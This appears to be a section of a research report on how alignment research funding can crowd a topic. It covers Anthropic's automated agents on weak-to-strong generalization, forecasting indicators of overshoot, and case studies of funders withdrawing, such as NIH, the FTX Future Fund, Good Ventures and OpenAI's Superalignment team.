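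The experiment also depended on the topic that OpenAI had created. The agents started with implementations of the earlier methods and a score that the server could calculate without a human judge. Few alignment problems have such a score, and Anthropic says it chose this one because it was unusually well suited to automation. The agents might have made much less progress on eliciting latent knowledge, for instance, because people had to judge each proposal in ARC's contest.

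This is weaker evidence for the critical-mass argument than it first appears. OpenAI supplied the task and the score in December 2023, before the surge, so the surge contributed only what the follow-up papers added, such as better methods to start from and a clearer idea of where methods fail. Anthropic didn't run the agents without the earlier methods, so we can't tell how much those methods helped.

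The experiment may be more useful for deciding what the next researcher should work on than for judging the last 30 teams. If an agent can search for better methods at $22 an hour, a person who develops one more method for the same test probably adds less than she would elsewhere. The topic could then be in overshoot for that kind of work, even if the earlier papers were worth writing. Designing tests whose results carry over to real training seems a better use of her time, because the agents had plenty of ideas but produced no measurable gain in production.

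### Four tests for any surge

The way a surge grows is a poor guide to its value. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, took six signs of a failed surge from earlier literature and applied them to cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water. The signs include an influential first paper, a fast rise and fall in the number of authors, and heavy use of journals that publish quickly. But successful oncogene research also grew fast, and a funder can't see the fall until most of the money is spent. Increased co-authorship is another of the six signs, yet it accompanied success in the networks Bettencourt and Kaiser studied.

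A funder would learn more by asking whether other people reuse the work. It should count papers in which an outside team runs the method, code or data, because citations overstate reuse. Weak-to-strong generalization does fairly well on this test, since Lang and colleagues ran OpenAI's code and Wen and colleagues ran earlier methods. But a method can become a popular comparison because it is easy to beat. A company using one of these methods to train a model it sold would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's trial gives no support for that use yet.

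The results should also hold up when another team repeats the work with different models and data. The basic finding has held up, with students outperforming weak teachers in several teams' experiments, but the size of the effect has varied. Wen and colleagues released their code and data, so an outside team could check the 0.97 result on a test set that the agents never saw.

In a useful surge, later papers address questions that the first one didn't. Two readers could check this by sorting the papers, with the dates hidden, into those that improve an existing score and those that address a new question. For weak-to-strong generalization, an alignment funder would count as new the papers on which labels to trust and whether a student model might deceive its teacher, but not those that only make strong models more capable.

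The last thing to check is where the people went next. A student who writes a forgettable paper may still justify her fellowship if she then spends ten years on scalable oversight, while someone who develops a widely reused method may never work on alignment again. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both OpenAI's original paper and Anthropic's experiment, but they are senior researchers, so their careers don't show what happened to newcomers. To find that out, someone would have to follow every first-time author and compare them with first-time authors on another topic of the same age, because many people leave any topic after one paper. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that learning a new field can take up to five years, so we should wait until about 2029 to judge whether the people who joined in 2024 stayed.

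## Early signs that a topic has too many entrants

A funder deciding this year whether to run another round can't wait until 2029 to see where people went next. Several groups have looked for earlier signs in publication records, and some have checked their forecasts against what happened. But most of them forecast growth rather than overshoot.

### Forecasting a surge

The test closest to alignment comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, in which Khanbayov and Kurban used 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. They counted a topic as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in some year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. They flagged a topic in advance if it met four criteria:

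- It was new, having first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. Of the topics they flagged, 27% surged (the precision), compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics (the base rate). They flagged 63% of the topics that surged (the recall).

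Out of 100 such topics, 13 or 14 surge. The criteria flag about 32 topics, of which 8 or 9 surge and 23 don't. They miss about 5 topics that surge. A flagged topic is twice as likely to surge as an average one, but a funder who acted on every flag would be wrong almost three times out of four.

The test was also a little easier than it looks. The five conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic's paper count could triple if its share of papers rose by about a third. Although the thresholds came from early data, Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after looking at five famous surges. One was in 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing scenes, which became popular only in 2024, so some knowledge of the test period probably influenced the design.

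Neglected alignment problems are hard to detect with these criteria. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold but did not meet them because researchers had been using the term since before 2020. AI control would probably have been too small a topic to include.

Khanbayov and Kurban also flagged mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the same field. It went from 27 papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025, and they think it could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. Even if they are right, we still won't know whether the last hundred papers were worth writing. A forecast of growth could be good news to a funder who thinks a topic is neglected.

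A much larger test had similar limits. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, made three-year forecasts for about 100,000 clusters of papers linked by citations. A cluster's growth counted as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by an average of more than 8% a year from its previous peak. The forecasts combined four measures: how recently that share had peaked, how recent the cluster's papers were, whether those papers had started citing newer work, and how many were in leading journals.

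They scored their forecasts with a formula from weather forecasting:

score = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags + missed surges)

Klavans and his colleagues aimed for a score of 25%, a target taken from an American intelligence research program. They reached it in six of nine broad fields and in ten of the eleven disciplines within computing. By the same formula, Khanbayov and Kurban's test scores 19/82, or 23%. Klavans and his colleagues had the harder task, because exceptional growth was rarer in their data. In 2013, for example, only about 4% of the clusters with at least 20 papers went on to grow that fast.

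However, they reached the target only after excluding clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the year of the forecast. With those clusters included, their score was below 25% every year. A funder of neglected problems would mostly be interested in the small clusters they left out.

Heavy funding isn't a reliable sign of a coming surge either. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) examined the biomedical topics named in the most grants from eight large funders, up to twenty per funder each year. Between 21% and 36% of these topics tripled within three years and reached at least 100 papers a year, compared with 22% of topics drawn at random from the same list of candidates. The most heavily funded topics may already have been large, and large topics seldom triple. Gracia matched grants to topics by name without checking the matches by hand, and the list of candidates came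 from his company's unpublished software.

### Topics that only insiders cite

A forecast of decline would be more useful for spotting overshoot, because people who join a topic just before interest in it collapses would often have done better elsewhere. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) found that 4,480 of 28,504 biomedical subfields had at least one two-year fall in citations that was extreme by the subfield's own past standards.

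In one study of scientific subfields, the main warning sign of collapse was that citations came mostly from people in or near the subfield's own circles of collaborators. The study used co-authorship records to map papers, placing those by people in the same circle close together, and measured the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them. The odds that a subfield would collapse the next year were 74% higher when this distance was one standard deviation below average than when it was one above, after controlling for the subfield's age, size, growth and citations.

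Kang and colleagues give the example of research on regrowing heart muscle from stem cells. An early paper from Piero Anversa's group quickly gained citations, but mostly from people close to the group. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the group's findings, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers. By contrast, an early paper on cancer immunotherapy gained citations slowly and spread to distant groups before it became famous.

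A 74% increase in the chance of collapse is less useful than it sounds, because collapses are rare. About 0.3% of subfields in the data collapsed in an average year, so the increase is roughly from 0.26% to 0.45%. A funder who closed every topic with such a narrow audience would close more than 200 for each one that was about to collapse.

Almost every new topic begins with a small circle of people who cite each other, and Kang and colleagues say such circles may be crucial for starting risky projects. A narrow audience is therefore more worrying in a topic that has already grown a lot. A team with Chinese public funding took up weak-to-strong generalization within about six months of OpenAI's paper, which hints at a wider audience, but nobody seems to have measured how wide it is.

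People who published in a subfield shortly before its collapse went on to publish less over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. The early entrants may have been more established. Funders also seem to have responded slowly, since researchers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants afterwards.

### What a funder could count

A funder also has records that outsiders don't, including the proposals it rejected. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the following indicators detects overshoot, and the delays are rough estimates.

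| Indicator | Source | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per award | Funder's records | None once the call closes | Rises if the program is prestigious, easy to apply to or short of money |
| Duplicate proposals | Funder's records | A few weeks | A narrowly worded call produces similar proposals |
| Spread of proposals across methods | Funder's records | A few weeks | Depends on how the funder defines the methods |
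| Time between similar results | Dates of preprints | Six months to two years | Gets shorter whenever more papers appear |
| Share of first-time authors | Lists of authors | One to two years | High in growing topics and in topics that people keep leaving |
| Share of papers varying one method on one benchmark | Full text of papers | One to two years | A shared benchmark can also be a sign of critical mass |

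The Alignment Project received 13 applications per award. If it had made half as many awards, that figure would have been 26, even with the same number of people interested. A funder would do better to count the different people who apply on each topic, and to keep the application form the same length from one round to the next so that the counts are comparable.

Counts of duplicate proposals need a similar correction. Twenty proposals make 190 possible pairs, and forty make 780. If any two proposals have a 2% chance of being near-duplicates, the funder should expect about 4 duplicate pairs among twenty proposals and 16 among forty, even though the proposals are no more alike. The share of pairs that are duplicates is therefore a better indicator than their number. Text-matching software like Myers's could find the closest pairs, and two people could then judge whether the proposals in each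 pair address the same question.

The share of first-time authors can be the same in a growing topic as in one that people are leaving. Half the authors are new if a topic doubles in a year and everyone stays, or if it stays the same size but newcomers replace half its authors. To tell these cases apart, a funder needs to know how many of last year's authors came back.

Gracia tested several possible early signs of a topic's growth based on who was publishing, including how quickly teams changed and how concentrated the work was. They looked promising, but after he adjusted for the size of each topic, he found that they mainly reflected the number of papers. A funder should therefore compare a topic's newcomers with those in other topics of about the same size and age.

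In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the methods, datasets and performance measures from 104,482 papers at 22 conferences. A funder could group a topic's papers by these entries to find those that vary one method on one benchmark, and check a sample by hand, since the model will have made mistakes.

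The database isn't reliable for measuring growth. It has only 264 papers from 2020 for five conferences combined, though one of them, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 papers that year by Khanbayov and Kurban's count. It also leaves out preprints and blog posts.

Similar results published close together can be a sign that teams are racing, but the gaps shrink as a topic attracts more papers, even without a race. Five similar papers a year will appear about ten weeks apart on average, and ten will appear about five weeks apart. A new model or dataset can also prompt several teams to start the same project at once. Some teams that lose a race never publish, so publication dates can understate the duplication.

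### Shannon entropy

A topic can become too narrow even if no two projects are the same. Shannon entropy is a measure of how evenly people are spread across approaches:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people using approach i, and the entropy is in bits. If four approaches have equal shares, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the largest contributes 0.36 and the others 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36 bits. If everyone uses the same approach, the entropy is 0.

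Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally popular approaches. Four equal shares give 4, while the uneven shares give about 2.6. The topic with uneven shares is therefore less diverse than one split equally among three approaches, even though people are using four.

The result depends heavily on the categories. If someone counts the approach with 70% as two approaches with 35% each, the entropy rises from 1.36 to 2.06 bits, although nobody has changed what they are doing. Applicants could have the same effect by relabelling a popular method, so a funder should define the categories before reading the proposals and keep them for later rounds.

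Entropy also doesn't depend on how many people work on a topic. Eight researchers split equally among four methods have the same entropy as 800 split the same way, but only the 800 are likely to hinder one another.

### Agents without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's AI agents chose ideas. They compared the nine agents that had each started in a different direction with nine others that had no assigned direction. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions) or filtering the data. The researchers then used entropy to measure how widely each team's ideas were spread across the families as the work went on.

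The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods, particularly self-training. Those with assigned directions stayed more spread out and reached a higher PGR.

Wen and colleagues deliberately kept the assigned directions vague. In preliminary tests, they instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse, partly because the pool leaned heavily toward self-training. A detailed list of projects from a single source, such as a funder, may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

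This evidence is only suggestive for human researchers. The agents were copies of one model, so they may have converged because they had the same first idea. They could also read each other's findings, and the comparison can't separate copying from thinking alike. Human researchers have different training and equipment, and they compete for credit and jobs, which might spread them out, as in Kitcher's model, or lead them to crowd onto whatever is easiest to publish.

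The experiment also had only one team in each condition, working on one problem. Its results would apply more directly to human researchers if many of them asked the same AI model what to work on. A funder could test the idea on people by assigning half of its fellows different broad directions at random and letting the others choose freely.

### Telling crowding from healthy growth

Fast growth, more applications and many first-time authors are common in both healthy and crowded topics, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two. Duplicate proposals, variations on one benchmark and falling entropy are more informative, because they can show that newcomers are repeating each other. But some repetition is useful, especially in a small topic where nobody has checked the main results. Entropy can also fall because one method has turned out to work.

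A topic may have too many entrants if proposals become more repetitive as people join. Suppose a call attracts 20 proposals that address 15 different questions, and a year later it attracts 60. If those 60 address 45 different questions, the topic has grown without becoming more repetitive. If they address only 18, the extra 40 proposals have added three questions. Unless the topic badly needs replications, most of those 40 applicants would probably add little to it.

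That still isn't enough to show overshoot, because none of the indicators in the table measures what the applicants would have contributed elsewhere. A funder could ask applicants what they would work on without the grant. It could also ask reviewers to compare the weakest proposal it plans to fund on the crowded topic with the strongest one it plans to reject on another. If reviewers usually prefer the proposal it plans to reject, the next grant should probably go to the other topic, though reviewers can be wrong and may favour topics they know.

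### When a program can still act

Funders can have little time to check for crowding before they commit money. OpenAI gave itself four weeks to choose the winners of its Superalignment grants, and in that time it could have looked for duplicate proposals and measured how widely the proposals were spread.

Indicators based on published papers would have come much later. Yao and colleagues list too few follow-ups from 2024 to show much about a trend, and most of the fellowship money had probably been spent by the time anyone could count those from 2025. A program with a single round can therefore use proposals to decide whom to fund, but can use papers only to judge that decision afterwards. A program with yearly rounds could use both when deciding whom to fund.

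A funder that watches many indicators will get false alarms. If each of the six in the table has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy topic, and the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. Choosing the best indicator after seeing the results creates a similar problem. Gracia tested this on his own search by shuffling the outcomes 20,000 times, so that no method could predict them. The best method in his catalogue still had as many as 47 successes out of 120, compared with about 27 for a random list.

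His remedy is to set the list of candidates, the date, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the outcome. A funder could do the same when it announces a call. For example, it might state that it will review a topic if more than 10% of pairs of proposals are near-duplicates, and keep a sealed list of the topics it expects to become crowded. The 10% threshold would be a guess in the first round, but after several rounds the funder could check whether the topics that crossed it had produced less.

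## What happens when a funder withdraws

A funder may stop paying for a topic because it finds the topic crowded, or for reasons unrelated to the research. This can harm people, research, or both. A stranded researcher is someone who moved to a topic because of a program and lost support when the program ended. An orphaned agenda is a line of research left without a funder or an institution to continue it. For example, a doctoral student can lose her grant while ten other groups continue working on her topic, or a whole team can find good jobs while nobody continues its project.

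The best measurements come from American biomedical research, where economists can link NIH grant records to people's later careers. For alignment, the evidence is mostly news reports and statements by the people involved.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's annual spending from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase too general to count as a steering program. It then almost stopped raising the budget, and by 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's real value to 6.6% below its 2004 level. The budget was still far larger than in 1998, but *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes what followed as a career crisis for young researchers.

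The NIH made fewer awards just as researchers were asking for more. These figures are for R01 grants, its standard award for an independent project, and their equivalents:

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to NIH funding | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous winners | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 5,730 | 4,677 |
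| Success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Across both groups, applications per award rose from 3.3 to 4.8. Freeman and Van Reenen say that researchers respond to a shortage of awards by submitting more proposals. A funder who used this ratio to judge how many new researchers had entered would therefore probably have overestimated the number.

Newcomers can face a squeeze even if a funder never cuts anything. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model that economists normally use for investment in machinery:

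researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − δ) × researchers last year

Here δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. If a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave annually, it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,200 in two years, it must take in 150 newcomers the first year and 155 the second. After that it needs only 60 a year, so openings fall by more than 60% although the field is larger than ever. If it grew to 1,200 over ten years instead, the yearly intake would rise from 70 to 79 and then fall to 60, a drop of about 24%.

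During the doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers rose quickly while the number of scientists running their own projects barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s. Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so, though they thought most of the rest would find research jobs outside universities. The imbalance had been growing since the 1980s, so the doubling wasn't its only cause.

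The effect on the research itself is less clear. Freeman and Van Reenen found little evidence that the doubling had sped up biomedical publishing, and they didn't trace which topics lost support afterwards. They also had no comparable field whose funding hadn't doubled, so they couldn't say exactly how many careers the slowdown changed.

### When a grant arrives a month late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) has a much better comparison. It covers only R01 grants that the NIH eventually renewed. For about a fifth of these, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out. The study used tax records to compare the jobs and pay of staff in those laboratories with those of staff in laboratories whose money arrived on time, before and after the renewal date.

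Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01 grant, and 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. In the single-grant laboratories, a late renewal had these effects:

- Staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40% that lasted at least five years.
- Graduate students and postdocs became 6.1 points more likely to have no US job, while faculty members' employment didn't change.
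- About half of the people who dropped out of US employment because of the gap had left the country, judging by their absence from the 2020 census.
- About 87% of those who dropped out published less than before.
- People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than similar staff whose funding had continued.

In laboratories with several grants, a late renewal had no measurable effect on jobs or pay, most likely because they could move salaries to another grant. These laboratories were also about twice as large and published twice as much, so they may have had other advantages.

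Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Staff seem to have left because they didn't know whether the money would come, a reasonable worry when only about one renewal application in five succeeded in a given year. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the grant arrived.

These laboratories kept their research agendas even though they lost people, since the NIH renewed every project in the sample. Most of the staff hadn't entered their topics because of a steering program, so they were stranded only in a loose sense. The effect was also small in absolute terms, at about three extra people in every hundred. A permanent loss of funding would presumably do more damage, but Tham and colleagues left out grants that the NIH never renewed.

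### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was a charitable fund financed by the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site that cited archived copies of the fund's website. More than $13 million of its announced grants went to projects at universities.

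FTX collapsed in November 2022, and grantees had no warning. In a joint resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told them that the fund's staff could no longer support their work but would try to answer questions as private individuals. Aschenbrenner announced OpenAI's Superalignment grants 13 months later, so at least one of the people who had run the fund was again involved in funding alignment research.

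Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science, is the clearest case of a stranded researcher. He dropped out when his FTX money failed to arrive. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that he told Reuters he hadn't realised at first that the collapse would affect him. Other researchers still worked on his subject, so its agenda wasn't abandoned, and we don't know whether the fund had drawn him to it.

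The collapse also threatened money that grantees had already received. FTX's customers had lost their deposits, and its bankruptcy estate could try to recover grants on behalf of creditors. Howcroft reported that some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to. The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million. It decided that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors and said it intended to return it, according to a copy of its statement on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several projects, moved to settle with the estate for $22.5 million, the full amount that Habryka said it had received from FTX in 2022.

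American law gave the bankruptcy estate two years to sue for the return of grants. A grantee who had spent her award on a year's salary could therefore have finished the project and still not known whether she would have to repay the money.

Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from grantees who had lost FTX money, and looked for other large donors to help. But it applied a higher bar than before, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, so a grantee could have met the Future Fund's standard and still failed to get a replacement grant.

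Some of the closures that followed had causes other than a lack of money. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit run by Oliver Habryka, closed its shared offices for alignment researchers in March 2023. According to the announcement quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run*, Habryka did this because he had lost trust in the community the offices served. He had doubted the community for some time, and FTX's collapse made his doubts much stronger.

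The technical safety field apparently kept growing, though estimates of its size are too rough to rule out a dip. The Alignment Research Center also continued its work. But a two-person project that lost its only grant could have ended without outsiders noticing, and nobody seems to have tracked the fund's grantees as a group.

Someone could still study what happened to the FTX Future Fund's grantees, because archived copies of its website list many of them. The most useful comparison would be between grantees who had received their money by November 2022 and similar ones who were still waiting for it. Both groups lived through the same scandal, but only the second lost the money at once. The first group's fear of having to repay their grants would make this comparison understate the effect of losing a grant.

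### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to stop funding a few smaller areas. It said that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that it had already notified the grantees immediately affected. It also said its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many causes. It didn't publish a list of the areas, how much notice it gave or the size of any final grants.

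A cut's share of the funder's budget is a poor guide to its effect on the recipients. If a foundation that gives $100 million a year withdraws $2 million from one topic, its budget hardly changes, but the topic could lose 80% of its funding.

Other funders may also take a withdrawal as evidence that the work is poor. Good Ventures tried to prevent this by stating that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it had made the decision itself rather than Open Philanthropy's staff. It hoped other donors would take over. Open Philanthropy had wanted to advise such donors as well for years, and reported that it began doing so on a large scale in 2024, with "a surprising degree of early success". It isn't clear how much of the new money reached the areas that Good Ventures had left.

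Lightcone is the best-documented case. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish alignment work. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for it over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for projects other than LessWrong and new work. After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's account, in which it said it had now lost two of its three biggest funders, the other being FTX. Lightcone added that, as far as it knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

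The third large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, kept supporting Lightcone, which asked its readers for the rest. Lightcone was still operating in December 2025, when Habryka (2025) wrote in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* that it needed about $2 million to get through the next year. Lightcone maintains a place to publish instead of pursuing one line of research, so its closure would have affected many agendas, including some whose researchers had never received money from Good Ventures.

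In 2024 Good Ventures declined to fund research on whether AI systems could have moral status, which some of Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, but by October 2025 it was open to such grants again. The refusal probably left few researchers without funding, because Open Philanthropy had hardly begun to fund the topic. But judging by the technician who left before the NIH's money arrived, a researcher who moved to another field in the meantime might not come back.

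### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, days after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that the company would fold the team's work into its wider research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* reported that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

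The company may have withdrawn support well before that. It had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. A team can therefore lose much of its funding while it still exists and its staff are still paid.

Work on weak-to-strong generalization continued after the team that created it was gone. Some of the team's research moved to Anthropic with Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, and researchers elsewhere kept publishing follow-ups.

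There is less evidence about the team's other topics. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized" at the company. This suggests some of the team's work may have lost support after the reorganisation, but it is one person's account.

The outside grants seem to have outlasted the team. OpenAI had promised applicants an answer by about mid-March 2024, two months before it dissolved the team, so it had probably committed most of the money by then. The University of Oxford's engineering department announced its grant about six months after the team ended, and described the work as still to come. The announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI paid the grant, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of payments, but nothing public suggests that it refused to honour an award.

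Grantees faced a harder moment when those awards ran out. A student whose one-year fellowship ended in mid-2025 could have applied to the UK's Alignment Project that August, but the government didn't announce the winners until February 2026. A gap of little more than a month can drive people out of biomedical laboratories, so a wait of half a year may have driven some fellows out of alignment research. But universities may have paid students to teach in the meantime, and nobody seems to have asked the fellows what happened to them.

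OpenAI helped pay for the Alignment Project, arguing that outside researchers were needed because nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last. The company was again funding external alignment research, but nearly two years after dissolving the team, through a fund it didn't run, and for a much wider range of topics.

### Withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI has since closed two more teams. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson called the change routine reorganisation and said the team's other six or seven members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, but couldn't say where. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That account comes from OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety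 Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

Neither team was a steering program. Many, if not all, of their members kept their jobs, so few people were stranded. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agendas survived, because a company can assign a task to another group without giving that group time to do it. A fair check would be to compare what each team published in its last year with what its successors published in the next.

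The UK government also withdrew when it decided not to hold the Alignment Project's promised second round. The 60 first-round winners kept their awards. The decision was most likely to hurt researchers who had turned down other work or delayed applying elsewhere because they expected a second round that summer, and they would not appear on any list of grantees.

### Notice, other funders and transferable skills

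| Withdrawal | Notice | Other funders | Use of skills elsewhere | Researchers | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH slowdown from 2004 | Gradual, but worse than people expected | None nearly as large | Many jobs outside universities | Newcomers competed for fewer openings | Continued overall |
| Late NIH renewals | Uncertain until the money came | Not measured; some laboratories had a second NIH grant | Poor, judging by lower pay | Trainees suffered most | Continued |
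| FTX, 2022 | None | Open Philanthropy, at a higher bar | Not measured | At least one student dropped out | Larger groups continued; small ones unknown |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Private; length unknown | Varied by area | Not measured | No public count | Lightcone survived; most areas unknown |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Little for staff; outside grants apparently continued | Other AI companies | Very good for senior staff | Leaders found work; fellows unknown | Weak-to-strong work continued elsewhere |

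Nobody measured the effect of notice, other funders or transferable skills in any of these cases. The study of late renewals comes closest, because it found that staff were much safer in laboratories with a second grant. But that grant also came from the NIH, so the study doesn't show what a second funder would have done. The table's evidence about alignment is all anecdotal. Leike's next job made the news but a first-year student's wouldn't, so the anecdotes overrepresent prominent people and organisations.

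When a funder withdraws, transferable skills protect researchers better than they protect research agendas. Someone who can train language models can quickly find well-paid work in industry, so a whole group can disappear within weeks of losing its grant. A mathematician who works on agent foundations may have fewer job options, so she is more likely to struggle to find other work, but also more likely to continue the research in her spare time.

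Advance notice has a similar drawback. It gives staff time to look for other jobs, and the best of them may find one before the money runs out. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required six months' warning whenever funding wasn't secure. If staff leave after such a warning, the laboratory has lost them even if its grant is later renewed. A funder can avoid this by stating which months it will definitely pay for, instead of warning that the money might stop.

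Of the three, other funders seem the most likely to help both people and agendas, provided they decide independently. If they all follow the largest funder, a topic with five funders can lose all of them at once.

### When leaving helps

A withdrawal can also undo overshoot. In the congestion example, sixteen researchers on one topic produced no net gain, while eight produced a net gain of 64 units. A funder who stopped supporting eight of the sixteen would help if those eight found equally useful work elsewhere. If they left research altogether, the topic's output would still rise from 64 units to 96, but only because the example assumes extra people get in each other's way. If the extra people had only repeated others' work, the gain would depend entirely on what the eight did next.

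The same cut could ruin a smaller topic. In the version where a topic needs six people to produce anything, eight researchers also gain 64 units. If one funder withdraws support from three of them, the remaining five are too few to produce anything, and the net gain of 64 becomes a loss of 20. Only three people lose their funding, but the whole agenda ends, including the part that other funders are still paying for.

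A funder also has little control over who leaves. In the study of late renewals, trainees left while faculty stayed. The latest entrants to a crowded topic are often trainees, so some of those who leave may be the people who were adding least to it. But Freeman and Van Reenen point out that training is worth more in a young researcher, who has more years left to use it. Her departure from a crowded topic does little harm if she moves to another one, but a great deal if she leaves research for good.

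## Caps, rotating priorities and sunset clauses compared

A funder can prepare for crowding and for its own departure by writing rules into a program before announcing it. A cap limits the money, the number of awards or the number of applications for one topic, group or person. Rotating priorities are a list of funded topics that the funder revises on a fixed schedule, so that no topic stays on the list by default. A sunset clause sets an end date when the program starts, after which the program closes or the funder must justify it again.

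Science agencies have used or proposed all of these rules, mostly to free up money for new people and new ideas. Their experience is better evidence about the rules' drawbacks than about whether the rules prevent overshoot.

### The NIH's plan to cap grants per person

In May 2017, the NIH announced plans to limit how much of its support any one scientist could hold, measured by a new Grant Support Index. BioSpace's opinion piece *How the NIH's New Approach Could Stifle Science* describes the limit as three major projects per person. The NIH expected the plan to free about 1,600 awards for other scientists, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *NIH proposes cap to balance funding distribution*.

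The NIH withdrew the plan about a month later. Research Professional News' *NIH scraps plans for a cap on grant numbers* (2017) reports that researchers and the agency's advisers had criticised it. NIH director Francis Collins explained the decision in *Launching the Next Generation Researchers Initiative to Strengthen the Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2017). He wrote that people overwhelmingly agreed on the need to help younger scientists, but many distrusted the index and feared that a cap would discourage team science, complex trials and shared infrastructure. Collins planned instead to set aside about $210 million at first for early- and mid-career scientists, rising to about $1.1 billion a year after five years if the budget allowed.

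The cap never took effect, so we don't know what it would have done. I doubt it would have prevented crowding, because it applied to people, not topics. Suppose ten scientists hold all 20 awards on a topic, and the funder limits each of them to one. If it gives the other ten awards to newcomers on the same topic, twice as many people will work on it. That helps if the topic lacks independent teams to check each other's results, but it makes crowding worse if too many people already work on the topic.

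A funder that caps spending on an alignment topic has to decide which projects count toward it. A project that uses interpretability to judge debates between AI systems, for example, could count toward interpretability, debate or both. Applicants could relabel their projects to fit whichever topic had room under its cap.

The NIH also tried to impose its limit on scientists who already held several grants and knew they would lose from it, while the people who would have won the 1,600 awards could not know they would benefit. A neglected alignment topic has few established grantees, so a funder should meet less resistance if it sets a cap before making the first awards.

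### Why a cap on awards does not cap the signal

A funder can decide how many people it pays, but not how many people its announcement persuades. If N people apply, A of them win awards, and a share r of the rejected applicants go ahead without one, then

newcomers = A + r × (N − A)

If 400 people apply, 40 receive awards and 10% of rejected applicants work on the topic anyway, the topic gets 40 funded newcomers and 36 unfunded ones. Capping the awards at 15 reduces the total from 76 to about 54. With only one award, there would still be about 41 newcomers, nearly all of them unfunded. These totals exclude people who took up the topic after reading the announcement but didn't apply.

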